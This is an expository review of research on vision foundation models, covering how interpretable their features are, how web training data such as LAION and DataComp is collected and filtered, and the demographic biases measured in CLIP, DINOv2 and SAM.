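All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Some of the four were trained with text and others without, so captions alone can't explain the gap. But ViT-B is the only supervised model of the same size, and the smaller ViT-S beat CLIP and DINOv3 by less than one point on localizability. The evidence that supervised and foundation models differ in general therefore comes largely from one network.

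DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings but the lowest localizability and agreement. People can evidently feel they understand a feature even when they can't locate it or describe it consistently, so a researcher's impression that DINOv2's features are clear is weak evidence that they are.

### Is there a trade-off with capability?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between localizability and performance on ImageNet classification (−0.48), ADE20k segmentation (−0.54) or a test of grouping patches by object (0.12). They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely unrelated.

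Six models are too few to support that conclusion. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet correlation runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes a strong trade-off. The paper also describes its correlations as Spearman, which use only the models' ranks. But *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists each model's accuracy, and those figures give −0.48 only as an ordinary Pearson correlation. The rank correlation is about −0.75, which is still not significant but looks less like independence.

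A comparison of two versions of DINOv2 does show a trade-off between localizability and accuracy. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a study with 119 participants, compared the original model with one that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's judgments of which images look alike. The fine-tuned version had higher localizability (86.8 versus 71.2) but lower ImageNet accuracy (77% versus 84%). The study didn't include a version fine-tuned on other data, so it can't show that the human judgments themselves caused the improvement in localizability.

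### Focal features and human similarity judgments

Two other properties did correlate with interpretability in the six-model study. The first is locality, or how concentrated a feature's heat map is. For a heat map **x** with n pixels, the researchers computed

$$H(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|\mathbf{x}\|_1/\|\mathbf{x}\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where ‖**x**‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖**x**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the map (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. A model's average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

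This makes sense, because a small region gives people something definite to point at or name. But the locality measure and the correct answers for the clicks both came from the same kind of heat map, so they are not independent. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how localised a neuron's activation is and how well people understood the neuron. They compared individual neurons rather than averages for whole models, so both results could be right.

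The second property is agreement with people about broad categories. In an odd-one-out test, a person or model picks the least similar of three images, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. On THINGS, one collection of such judgments, agreement with human choices correlated with localizability at 0.84 (approximate 95% interval 0.09 to 0.98). On a second collection, the correlation was 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine visual differences showed no significant correlation.

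That last result seems to conflict with the fine-tuning experiment, which used judgments of fine visual similarity. However, the six models agreed with those judgments at similar rates, from 83.5% to 87.8%, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The fine-tuned DINOv2 reached 95.5%, and its features were visibly more localised, so locality may explain its higher score.

The researchers cite DINOv3 as an example of a capable model whose training for local features also made it easier to understand. It led DINOv2 by about nine points in the six-model study and by seven points in the fine-tuning study, where the difference was not statistically significant.

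The six-model paper reports more than 30 correlations between interpretability and other properties. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

### Does the ranking hold up?

Colin and colleagues checked whether the results depended on RISE by scoring the same clicks with HSIC, another method for making heat maps. ViT-B still came first, with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind and had moved ahead of ViT-S (69.2). DINOv2 (64.9) and SigLIP (57.8) remained at the bottom. The low scores of these two models are therefore more robust than ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

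Using CLIP to score descriptions could favour CLIP's own features. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Among the base-size models, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, even when SigLIP was the scorer. Scoring whole photographs instead of crops also made little difference.

Because SAEs vary between training runs, the researchers trained a second one for each model and kept only the features that had a similar counterpart in the second SAE. This changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the other four.

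They also considered how well each model's SAE reconstructs its activations. R² was about 0.72 for the supervised models and 0.90 for SigLIP, so poor reconstruction can't explain SigLIP's low scores. But across the six models, the correlation between R² and plausibility is about −0.94, almost as strong as the one for locality. The supervised models' features may seem clearer partly because their SAEs omit more of what is hard to describe. Six models are too few to separate this explanation from locality.

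The features were chosen by their importance to ImageNet classification, and the paper neither tests this choice nor lists it as a limitation. It may favour the supervised models, which were trained on image labels. It could also miss features that matter for other tasks, such as DINOv2's outline features, which segmentation relies on. Repeating the experiment with features chosen at random, or for their importance to segmentation, would show whether the gap is general.

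Which model appears easiest to interpret depends on the automated measure used. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared SAE features from DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT, using three SAE designs and three datasets. The ViT had the highest monosemanticity score in all nine combinations. They also had a language model guess each feature's meaning from captions of image regions and then predict the feature's activations on other images. The ViT ranked first for the accuracy of these predictions in one combination and last in six. Prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 with people's performance in a small survey, but with only 14 images the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

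## What web collection and filtering put into the data

An image encoder learns its features from its training data, so some of its faults come from curation, the choice of which collected images or image-text pairs to include. For models like CLIP, the text is usually alt-text, a description that a website can attach to an image for screen readers or for when the image doesn't load.

Alt-text is often missing or poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had uninformative text, such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text mainly to rank higher in search engines. An image can enter a dataset built from alt-text only if someone attached text to it, and that text may not describe what the image shows.

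### From 88 billion links to 1.4 billion pairs

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, documented each step from the web to a training set. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted image links with alt-text from its snapshots between 2014 and 2022:

| Step | Image-text pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Links with alt-text, without exact repeats | 88 billion |
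| Downloads attempted | 40 billion |
| Pairs downloaded | 16.8 billion |
| After removing unsafe images and text | 13.6 billion |
| After removing near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Random subset, released as CommonPool | 12.8 billion |
| Best filtered subset, DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion |

More than half of the attempted downloads produced no pair, so images from short-lived websites are probably underrepresented even before content filtering. The safety filters then removed about 19% of the pairs. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive, so the safety filters may also affect some groups more than others.

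CommonPool is the starting point for the DataComp benchmark. Participants choose a subset of it, and a standard program trains a CLIP model on that subset and tests it on 38 tasks. The model design and the amount of computation are fixed, so differences in the scores come mainly from the data. With the same ViT-L/14 model and the same computation, Gadre and colleagues report:

| Training data | Pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
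|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original dataset | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs as LAION-400M but raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. The best filter raised accuracy by 6.9 points over unfiltered CommonPool, so which pairs a model sees can matter much more than how many there are. But these scores favour data that help with the chosen tests, and a higher average doesn't guarantee better worst-group accuracy.

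### Four ways to choose the images

The datasets behind CLIP, its open reproductions, DINOv2 and SAM differ mainly in how their makers decided what to include:

| Dataset | Model | Size | Source | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebImageText | CLIP | 400 million pairs | Undisclosed websites | Text contains one of 500,000 queries |
| LAION-5B | OpenCLIP | 5.85 billion pairs | Common Crawl | CLIP similarity above a threshold |
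| LVD-142M | DINOv2 | 142 million images | Web crawl and existing datasets | Similarity to images in existing datasets |
| SA-1B | SAM | 11 million photographs, 1.1 billion masks | One photo provider | Licensed photographs, with masks that SAM made |

OpenAI built its list of 500,000 queries largely from Wikipedia. According to Radford and colleagues, the list contains every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English edition, common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. They included at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query to stop common subjects from dominating. If the web had 5 million pairs for "dog" and 400 for "okapi", the cap would reduce the ratio from 12,500:1 to 50:1.

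CLIP's cap of 20,000 image-text pairs per query limits common subjects but doesn't add pairs for rare ones. If each pair counts towards one query, 400 million pairs are enough for only 20,000 of the 500,000 queries (4%) to reach the cap, and the average is 800 pairs per query. The imbalance between common and rare subjects affects how well CLIP recognises rare concepts.

MetaCLIP is an open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's method of collecting CLIP's training pairs. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the approach as matching texts to a list of keywords and resampling them so that the keywords are more evenly represented. The approach doesn't need an existing CLIP model to score the pairs. Researchers can inspect the method, but the pairs MetaCLIP collects are not the ones OpenAI used.

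DINOv2's dataset involves no text. Oquab and colleagues collected 1.3 billion web images and removed near-duplicates and images too similar to their evaluation data, which left 744 million. They then searched these for images resembling those in existing datasets. For each photograph in ImageNet-22k, a large version of ImageNet, they retrieved the four most similar web images, and for each training photograph in the standard ImageNet they retrieved 32. For smaller datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and drew at most a million images per dataset from the clusters that matched it. They used 1,020 flower photographs to select a million web images this way.

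ImageNet-22k and the images retrieved for the two ImageNet collections therefore make up about 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%. The network that measured similarity was also trained on ImageNet-22k. DINOv2 learns without labels, but its training images still depend largely on what earlier researchers chose to photograph and label. The smaller datasets include training images from several benchmarks that Oquab and colleagues used to test DINOv2, such as those for aircraft, cars and food. The benchmarks they kept out of the retrieval, such as iNaturalist's photographs of species, are a better test of how the model handles unfamiliar subjects.

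SA-1B contains licensed photographs rather than images scraped from the web. Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues obtained them from a provider that works directly with photographers, and blurred faces and licence plates in the released version. They estimate that 54% of the photographs come from high-income countries, compared with 89% in COCO, an older segmentation dataset. Still, only 2.8% come from Africa and 0.9% from low-income countries.

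SAM itself had a large part in making the masks:

1. Annotators used SAM to outline objects, starting with the most prominent, and produced 4.3 million masks. The team encouraged them to go on to the next image once a mask took over 30 seconds.
2. Software filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added 5.9 million for the objects it had missed.
3. SAM generated masks on its own from a grid of 32 × 32 points on each photograph. The team kept those with a high predicted IoU whose outline barely changed when the cut-off between object and background moved slightly.

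The team retrained SAM several times during the first two stages, and the released dataset contains only masks from the third. This selection probably favours objects whose edges SAM could already trace easily.

To check quality, annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks, and 94% of the corrected masks had an IoU above 90% with the original. Because the annotators started from SAM's masks, high agreement was more likely than if they had drawn new ones. The check also can't measure how many objects SAM missed, because those have no mask to correct.

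### How one CLIP model selects data for the next

OpenAI never released its dataset, so most open versions of CLIP train on LAION's data (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). LAION, a volunteer-led research organisation, used OpenAI's published CLIP model to filter image-text pairs, keeping those whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least a threshold τ.

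Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set the threshold τ to 0.3 for *LAION-400M* after looking at examples. For the larger *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other text, which removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. DataComp's version of the filter keeps the top 30% of pairs. That cutoff falls at 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with another, so the score is not an absolute measure of how well a text describes an image.

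A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a photograph shows waakye, a Ghanaian dish of rice and beans, and CLIP has rarely seen the word:

| Alt-text | CLIP similarity | Result at τ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rice and beans" | 0.31 | kept |
| "Delicious food on a plate" | 0.29 | kept |
| "Waakye" | 0.22 | removed |

The filter rejects the most specific description because the filter model hasn't learned the word. A new CLIP model trained on the filtered data then has little chance to learn it. If developers use that model as their next filter, it will tend to reject the same image-text pairs.

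However, the model trained on DataComp-1B, which also relies on CLIP filtering, beat OpenAI's CLIP by 3.7 points on ImageNet, so the new model doesn't simply copy the old one. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that a more accurate CLIP model isn't always a better filter. They suggest that the filter may favour data similar to CLIP's own training set, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this directly.

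### Whose images the filter removes

To find out what such a filter excludes, Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million CommonPool pairs and kept the top 30%. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool doesn't record which groups people belong to, so they estimated this from words in the text, automatic face analysis and website locations.

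Texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than texts with other identity words. English text had a pass rate of 48%, so its share rises from 35.5% of the sample to roughly 57% after filtering. Websites from Western countries also passed more often than others. This gap was smaller and less consistent within English text, so language explains part of it. English-centred filtering may contribute to differences in accuracy between countries.

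Hong and colleagues analysed about 11,000 images in which Amazon's Rekognition software found exactly one face. Filtering raised the number of images labelled male from 142 to 164 for every 100 labelled female. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented. Among people who appeared to be under 20, however, female faces were more common and passed the filter at a higher rate than male faces.

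A second gender comparison on the same images matched CLIP embeddings to a set of faces with known gender. The pass rates were 24.9% for women and 27.6% for men. The size of this gap is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5 percentage points.

The results for race don't follow the same pattern. White faces made up 66.8% of the images but had a lower pass rate than Latino and Black faces, and Asian faces had the lowest rate. Exclusion amplification therefore describes only some of the differences.

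These comparisons don't prove that the filter rejects a pair because of the person shown. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, so their pairs would pass even a fair filter more often. Stock-photo sites, which rely on descriptions to sell images, had by far the highest pass rate of any website category. Whatever the reason for the skew, it is still in the data used to train the model.

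### Hateful, sexual and illegal content

An image-caption pair can pass a similarity filter and still be harmful, since an insulting caption may match its image closely. Birhane and colleagues raised this problem in their 2021 audit of LAION-400M. According to a summary by Hong and colleagues, that audit and a later one from 2023 together found hateful text, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B.

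In another study, published in 2024, Birhane and colleagues found that training on the larger LAION dataset could strengthen harmful stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals.

LAION's makers tagged offensive material and left it in, so that users could decide what to exclude. Their classifier marked 3% of LAION-5B's images as not safe for work. They did try to remove illegal content, using CLIP embeddings to detect it.

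LAION's unsafe-content classifier failed to tag some images of child sexual abuse. In 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, identified thousands of such images in LAION-5B using several techniques, including hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION, in 2024. The revision doesn't change models already trained on the original.

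DataComp removes unsafe pairs instead of tagging them, but it misses some too. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs come from websites in categories such as pornography or violence, though many of these pairs may be harmless. Among about 4,100 such pairs in their sample, they found 211 with sexually explicit text, 11 of which also passed the CLIP filter. They did not examine the images, so the true number of explicit pairs is probably higher.

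### From word counts to gender bias in CLIP

The audits show what is in the data but not how much of it a model learns. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured the link between data and model by labelling people across the whole dataset. A detector found 277 million people, and the researchers kept the 200 million whose outlines were large enough to judge.

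For gender, three multimodal language models labelled a sample of 3 million people. The team used 100,000 of these examples, nearly all with unanimous labels, to train and test a classifier, which then labelled everyone else. The labels record perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, not how people identify themselves. On 648 images checked by two reviewers, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed a gender where the reviewers saw no clear cues. Agreement on race was far from perfect, but the classifier agreed with the reviewers about as often as they agreed with each other.

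Men account for 42% of the detected people and women for 35%. Girrbach and colleagues then selected images whose alt-text contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the dataset:

| Perceived group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
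| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A group that makes up 2% of all images would make up about 6% of the crime-related ones if its share rose by 206%. The count doesn't distinguish suspects from victims, police officers or actors, but neither does CLIP's training objective.

To connect the data with the model, the researchers used words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each category c, they took the images with that word in the alt-text that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured the bias of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

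$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to images of women}-\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to images of men}}{\text{standard deviation of the similarities over all these images}}$$

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 to images of women and 0.22 to images of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, d would be 1. A negative d means the word is closer to images of men.

Across 2,261 categories, a linear fit on the share of women in the data explained much of the variation in the model's gender bias. R² was 0.71 when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other image sets. Results were similar across 12 CLIP models, though weaker for a second list of more general terms. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of LAION-5B, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as the data explaining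 60–70% of gender bias.

That percentage refers to differences between words. If CLIP associated every category a little more strongly with men, R² would stay the same, so it doesn't show how much of any overall tilt toward men comes from the data. The study didn't retrain CLIP on data with different counts, so other properties of the data that vary with the counts, such as indirect links between words, may cause part of the effect. Because an earlier CLIP model selected the pairs in LAION-400M, the counts may already reflect that model's biases.

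Simple counts predict the model's associations better than one might expect, given how much happens in training. Allowing for nonlinear relationships raised R² by only one to three points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people perceived as non-white.

### What outsiders can't learn about closed datasets

Researchers outside OpenAI can measure the original CLIP's gender bias, but they can't repeat this analysis because they can't count how often each word appeared with women or men in the training data. They therefore can't tell how much of the bias came from the websites, the query list or the training method. A reconstruction such as MetaCLIP can suggest what the counts might have been, but it can't confirm them.

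Oquab and colleagues published a list of DINOv2's source datasets and the number of images retrieved for each, but not the 142 million images. Outsiders can calculate ImageNet's share of the data, but they can't count the people in the images or check how well the retrieval worked.

Even public datasets become harder to study over time. LAION distributes links rather than images, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of LAION-400M. Thiel could still find illegal images in LAION-5B because its links were public, but no outsider can run the same search on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs.

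## Differences by gender, race, age, country and income

Counting words in the training captions can show which groups appear beside "criminal", but users of a trained model see only its output, such as a label, a caption or a list of search results. Researchers have used photographs of faces to compare these outputs across groups of people, and photographs of household objects to compare them across countries and incomes.

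### Faces with crime and animal labels

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes an early bias test at OpenAI, in which CLIP's ViT-L/14 version classified 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. The researchers gave it 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven race categories, and added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

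CLIP gave 4.9% of all the photographs a non-human label, with a confidence interval from 4.6% to 5.4%. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The results by race were:

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
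| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black people received a non-human label almost twice as often as any other group, which repeats an old racist insult. White people received crime labels most often, although they are underrepresented in LAION-400M images with crime-related captions. This mismatch may arise because OpenAI's CLIP was trained on a different dataset, or because of the label list.

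CLIP picks the label on the list that is most similar to the image, so a group can receive a harmful label more often because its images are closer to that label, or because the correct label fits its images poorly. OpenAI also tested CLIP's race classification on FairFace. Zero-shot CLIP was right for 58.3% of white people and 91.3% of everyone else, while a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings reached 93.4% and 92.8%. The image embeddings contained the distinction, but the text label for white people matched them badly, perhaps because captions seldom mention that somebody is white. A poorly matched correct label would make CLIP more likely to choose "criminal" instead, but OpenAI did not test this explanation.

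### Why the label list is part of the bias

Age shows the effect of the list more directly. People under 20 were the most likely to receive a harmful label of either kind, so Agarwal and colleagues added one more label, "child", and classified the same photographs again:

| Age | Harmful labels, original list | Harmful labels with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
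| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The original list described everyone as a man or a woman, so it had no good label for a six-year-old. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a boy's photograph has these similarities, and ignore the other labels:

| Label | Cosine similarity | Probability without "child" | Probability with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latino man" | 0.20 | 27% | 0.7% |
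| "suspicious person" | 0.21 | 73% | 1.8% |
| "child" | 0.25 | not on the list | 97.6% |

Adding "child" to the list of labels gives the boy a correct label, but the photograph's similarity to "suspicious person" stays at 0.21, so a user who writes a different list may bring the harmful label back. Adults hardly benefited from the new label because it didn't describe them.

This means the bias depends partly on the user's list. Developers can test a conventional classifier's fixed set of classes before release, but they cannot test every list that users might write for CLIP, which accepts any words.

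The probability cutoff for showing a label can also affect how much gender bias appears. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a cutoff of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

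OpenAI also tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress, using labels that commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words about hair more often to women. Yet it identified the gender of every member correctly, and it classified gender with over 95% accuracy for every race category in FairFace. A model can therefore recognise groups equally accurately and still treat them differently in other respects.

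### Later tests of CLIP models

Gadre and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on their best DataComp models and found that these models also labelled a significant proportion of people "criminal". DataComp blurs the faces in its training images, but its models still recognised race, gender and age well above chance. Gadre and colleagues suggest that some faces escaped the blurring, or that the models used skin colour or clues outside the face.

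Training on more data may worsen bias. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on the two billion English image-text pairs of LAION-5B. With the larger dataset, the average probability of the label "human being" for a set of face photographs fell from 0.186 to 0.094. For Black women, the average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.45. The paper describes the increase for Black men as nearly threefold in one place and fivefold in another, so only its direction is clear. The effect also seems to depend on the model. According to a review by Girrbach and colleagues, later work found that more LAION data raised the rate of "criminal" labels for Black and Latino men in some large models but lowered it in some small ones.

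*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 15 words to the list of labels one at a time, some insulting, some flattering and some neutral. ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, chose "genius" more often for men than for women. The neutral words can expose a less obvious bias, for example if a model labels men "man" but often labels women "person". CLIP was comparatively poor at recognising white people in FairFace when these words were added, which fits the explanation that its label for them is weak.

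*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports tests of multilingual versions of older CLIP models on FairFace, using crime and animal labels in ten languages. The researchers conclude that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English counterpart, but their numbers don't clearly support this. For crime labels in English, the text gives one model, NLLB-CLIP, a gender skew of 2.58, but the tables give 0.07, far below the 1.19 of the English model with the same image encoder. The skew measure is also unstable because it divides one group's score by another's, so scores of 0.02 and 0.001 give a skew of 19.

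Tests on one label list can't show which design choices make CLIP models biased. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, therefore compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Instead of counting labels, they measured whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another. For an image or text w, let A be a set of pleasant examples and B a set of unpleasant ones:

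$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over both groups. If s averaged 0.03 for photographs of young people and 0.01 for photographs of old people, with a standard deviation of 0.04, d would be 0.5 in favour of the young. Ghate and colleagues compared groups this way by race, gender and age. As a check, they also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

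The choice of training dataset predicted the effect size, but the model's design, its number of parameters and the size of the dataset were not significant predictors. Compared with CC12M, a dataset that removes some references to people's names and social groups, most other large datasets raised the average effect size by 0.31 to 0.40. Training on DFN, which a neural network filtered to improve accuracy, raised it by 0.61. Ghate and colleagues conclude that such filtering worsens social bias.

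However, their regression pools all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons. A model that more strongly associates flowers with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness gets a higher "bias" score, even though this is not a social bias. The same problem affects their finding that more accurate models are more biased. The correlation between accuracy and effect size was 0.44 to 0.82 for the flower and weapon tests. For people, the reported positive correlation was 0.35, in the race test that used only images. In two gender tests, more accurate models were more favourable to men, contrary to the expected stereotype. These results are good evidence that data matters more than model size, but weak evidence that filtering for accuracy makes CLIP more prejudiced against people.

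The tests that compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words are the most similar to zero-shot labelling. In these tests, photographs of African Americans were on average closer to the pleasant words than photographs of European Americans, the opposite of the expected stereotype. This is consistent with the high share of crime labels for white people in OpenAI's test. But the result depends heavily on the words used, since Black people received non-human labels at the highest rate in the same OpenAI test.

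Tschannen and colleagues ran a narrower test on SigLIP and its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2, checking whether the models associate images of random objects, such as cars, with "men" or "women". The original SigLIP associated them with "men" more than 85.5% of the time, which is 35.5 points from an even split. SigLIP 2, whose developers filtered the training data to reduce such bias, was 7.3 points away. The result is encouraging for gender, but the test did not cover crime or animal labels, and its images don't show the people whom those labels would harm.

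### Does CLIP's bias carry over to other systems?

Many systems use CLIP's image encoder without its zero-shot labels. A chatbot that uses the encoder to process pictures might inherit CLIP's associations, or further training might replace them.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this by building ten small multimodal language models, each from a different CLIP model. They chose the ten CLIP models from 29 so that general accuracy was similar but levels of bias differed. For each one, they froze both CLIP and the language model Phi-3 and trained a small network to connect them. They used the same training data and settings for all ten, so the CLIP model was the main difference.

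One of their measures of bias in CLIP is MaxSkew. CLIP retrieves the 1,000 faces that best match a description that doesn't mention a group, such as "a smart person". If group a makes up a share fₐ of these faces and a share fₐ′ of the whole collection, then

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_a\ \log\frac{f_a}{f_a'}$$

If men made up half the collection and 700 of the 1,000 results, the value would be log(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34. A second measure compares how often CLIP finds the correct caption for images of different groups. Ramos and colleagues measured whether the finished systems answered questions as accurately and wrote captions as well for each group. They also checked whether the answers and captions depended on a person's gender or skin tone more than the reference data did.

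None of the 28 correlations between bias in CLIP models and bias in the systems built on them was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). If a CLIP model performed better on lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not necessarily do the same.

This is weak evidence that bias doesn't carry over, because it comes from only ten models. By a standard approximation, even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63. The models also come from one family and have similar accuracy, which limits how much they can differ.

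A more basic limitation is that a correlation only shows whether the most biased CLIP models produce the most biased systems. If all ten models passed on the same stereotype to the same degree, every system would be biased, but the correlation wouldn't show it. Ramos and colleagues' explanation leaves this possibility open. They found that the connecting network made the ten models' embeddings more alike, raising the average similarity between models from 0.940 to 0.994. They argue that each CLIP model adapts to the same frozen language model, so all the systems end up with similar biases. If so, the choice among these CLIP models matters less for fairness, but all the systems could still be biased.

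The result may also not apply to other uses of CLIP. Ramos and colleagues trained the connecting network on hundreds of thousands of captioned images, plus questions and instructions. They cite earlier work on vision models in which bias from pretraining did affect the finished model when the new training data was scarce or biased. A hospital that trains a classifier on a few hundred images is closer to the scarce-data case.

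Measuring CLIP's bias on a single set of images is unreliable. Ramos and colleagues measured gender bias in 29 models on a set of photographs, which they divided into groups with similar content. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. Across the models, bias on the whole set correlated with bias on watermarked photographs (0.59) but not with bias on sports photographs (−0.01). The CLIP model that is least biased on a general test may therefore not be the least biased for a particular use.

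Tests of complete systems do not identify where a bias came from. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models with photographs of faces and questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions could not be answered from a face, so the right response was to decline, an option that CLIP's zero-shot rule lacks. The main failure was that the models answered anyway, inferring qualifications, threat, illness or a profession from the face. The weakest model did so on 99% of these questions. Unequal treatment of groups was a smaller problem. A system that labels faces from every group "suspicious" equally often would pass a test of group differences and still be useless and harmful.

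### DINOv2 and SAM on photographs of people

DINOv2 can't label a face until someone trains a classifier on it. To test it for harmful labels, its developers trained a linear classifier on 619 ImageNet-22k classes, which they grouped as human, possibly human, non-human and crime-related. They then used it to classify 2,955 images of people who had stated their own gender and age, and counted every label that ranked in the top five with a probability of at least 0.1.

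The classifier gave nobody a non-human label, and it gave crime-related labels in only two cases, where the background contained bars that looked like prison bars. It gave a human label to about 97% of women and 85% of men. Men often received "possibly human" labels instead, mainly because those labels include "beard".

DINOv2's results look far better than CLIP's, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. OpenAI had CLIP choose among 21 labels, a third of them harmful, including the vague and insulting "suspicious person". DINOv2's classifier chose among hundreds of object categories, which it had learned from labelled photographs. The results show that DINOv2's features don't make harmful mislabelling inevitable, but a developer could still introduce it by training a classifier on prejudiced labels.

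SAM outlines objects without naming them, so the relevant bias would be outlining some groups of people less accurately than others. Kirillov and colleagues tested for this by simulating one or three clicks on photographs of people. They found no significant difference between people who appeared feminine and masculine, or between skin tones. SAM did best on people who appeared older, but the confidence interval was wide. With one click, SAM outlined clothing more accurately on people who appeared masculine than on people who appeared feminine, and the gap narrowed with three clicks.

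A single click on clothing is ambiguous, so some of this gap may come from which candidate mask SAM ranks first rather than from how well it finds edges. Kirillov and colleagues warn that biases may still arise when SAM is part of a larger system. SAM 3 also accepts phrases as prompts, so it can misjudge who or what fits a description, an error the 2023 tests could not measure.

### Household objects and family income

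The standard test for country and income is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in people's homes, such as toothbrushes and clothes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) describes a version with 38,479 images from 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes, adjusted for family size, range from $26.90 to $19,671. Each photograph is labelled with the household's location and income, so researchers can check whether a model recognises a stove or a toilet equally well in rich and poor homes.

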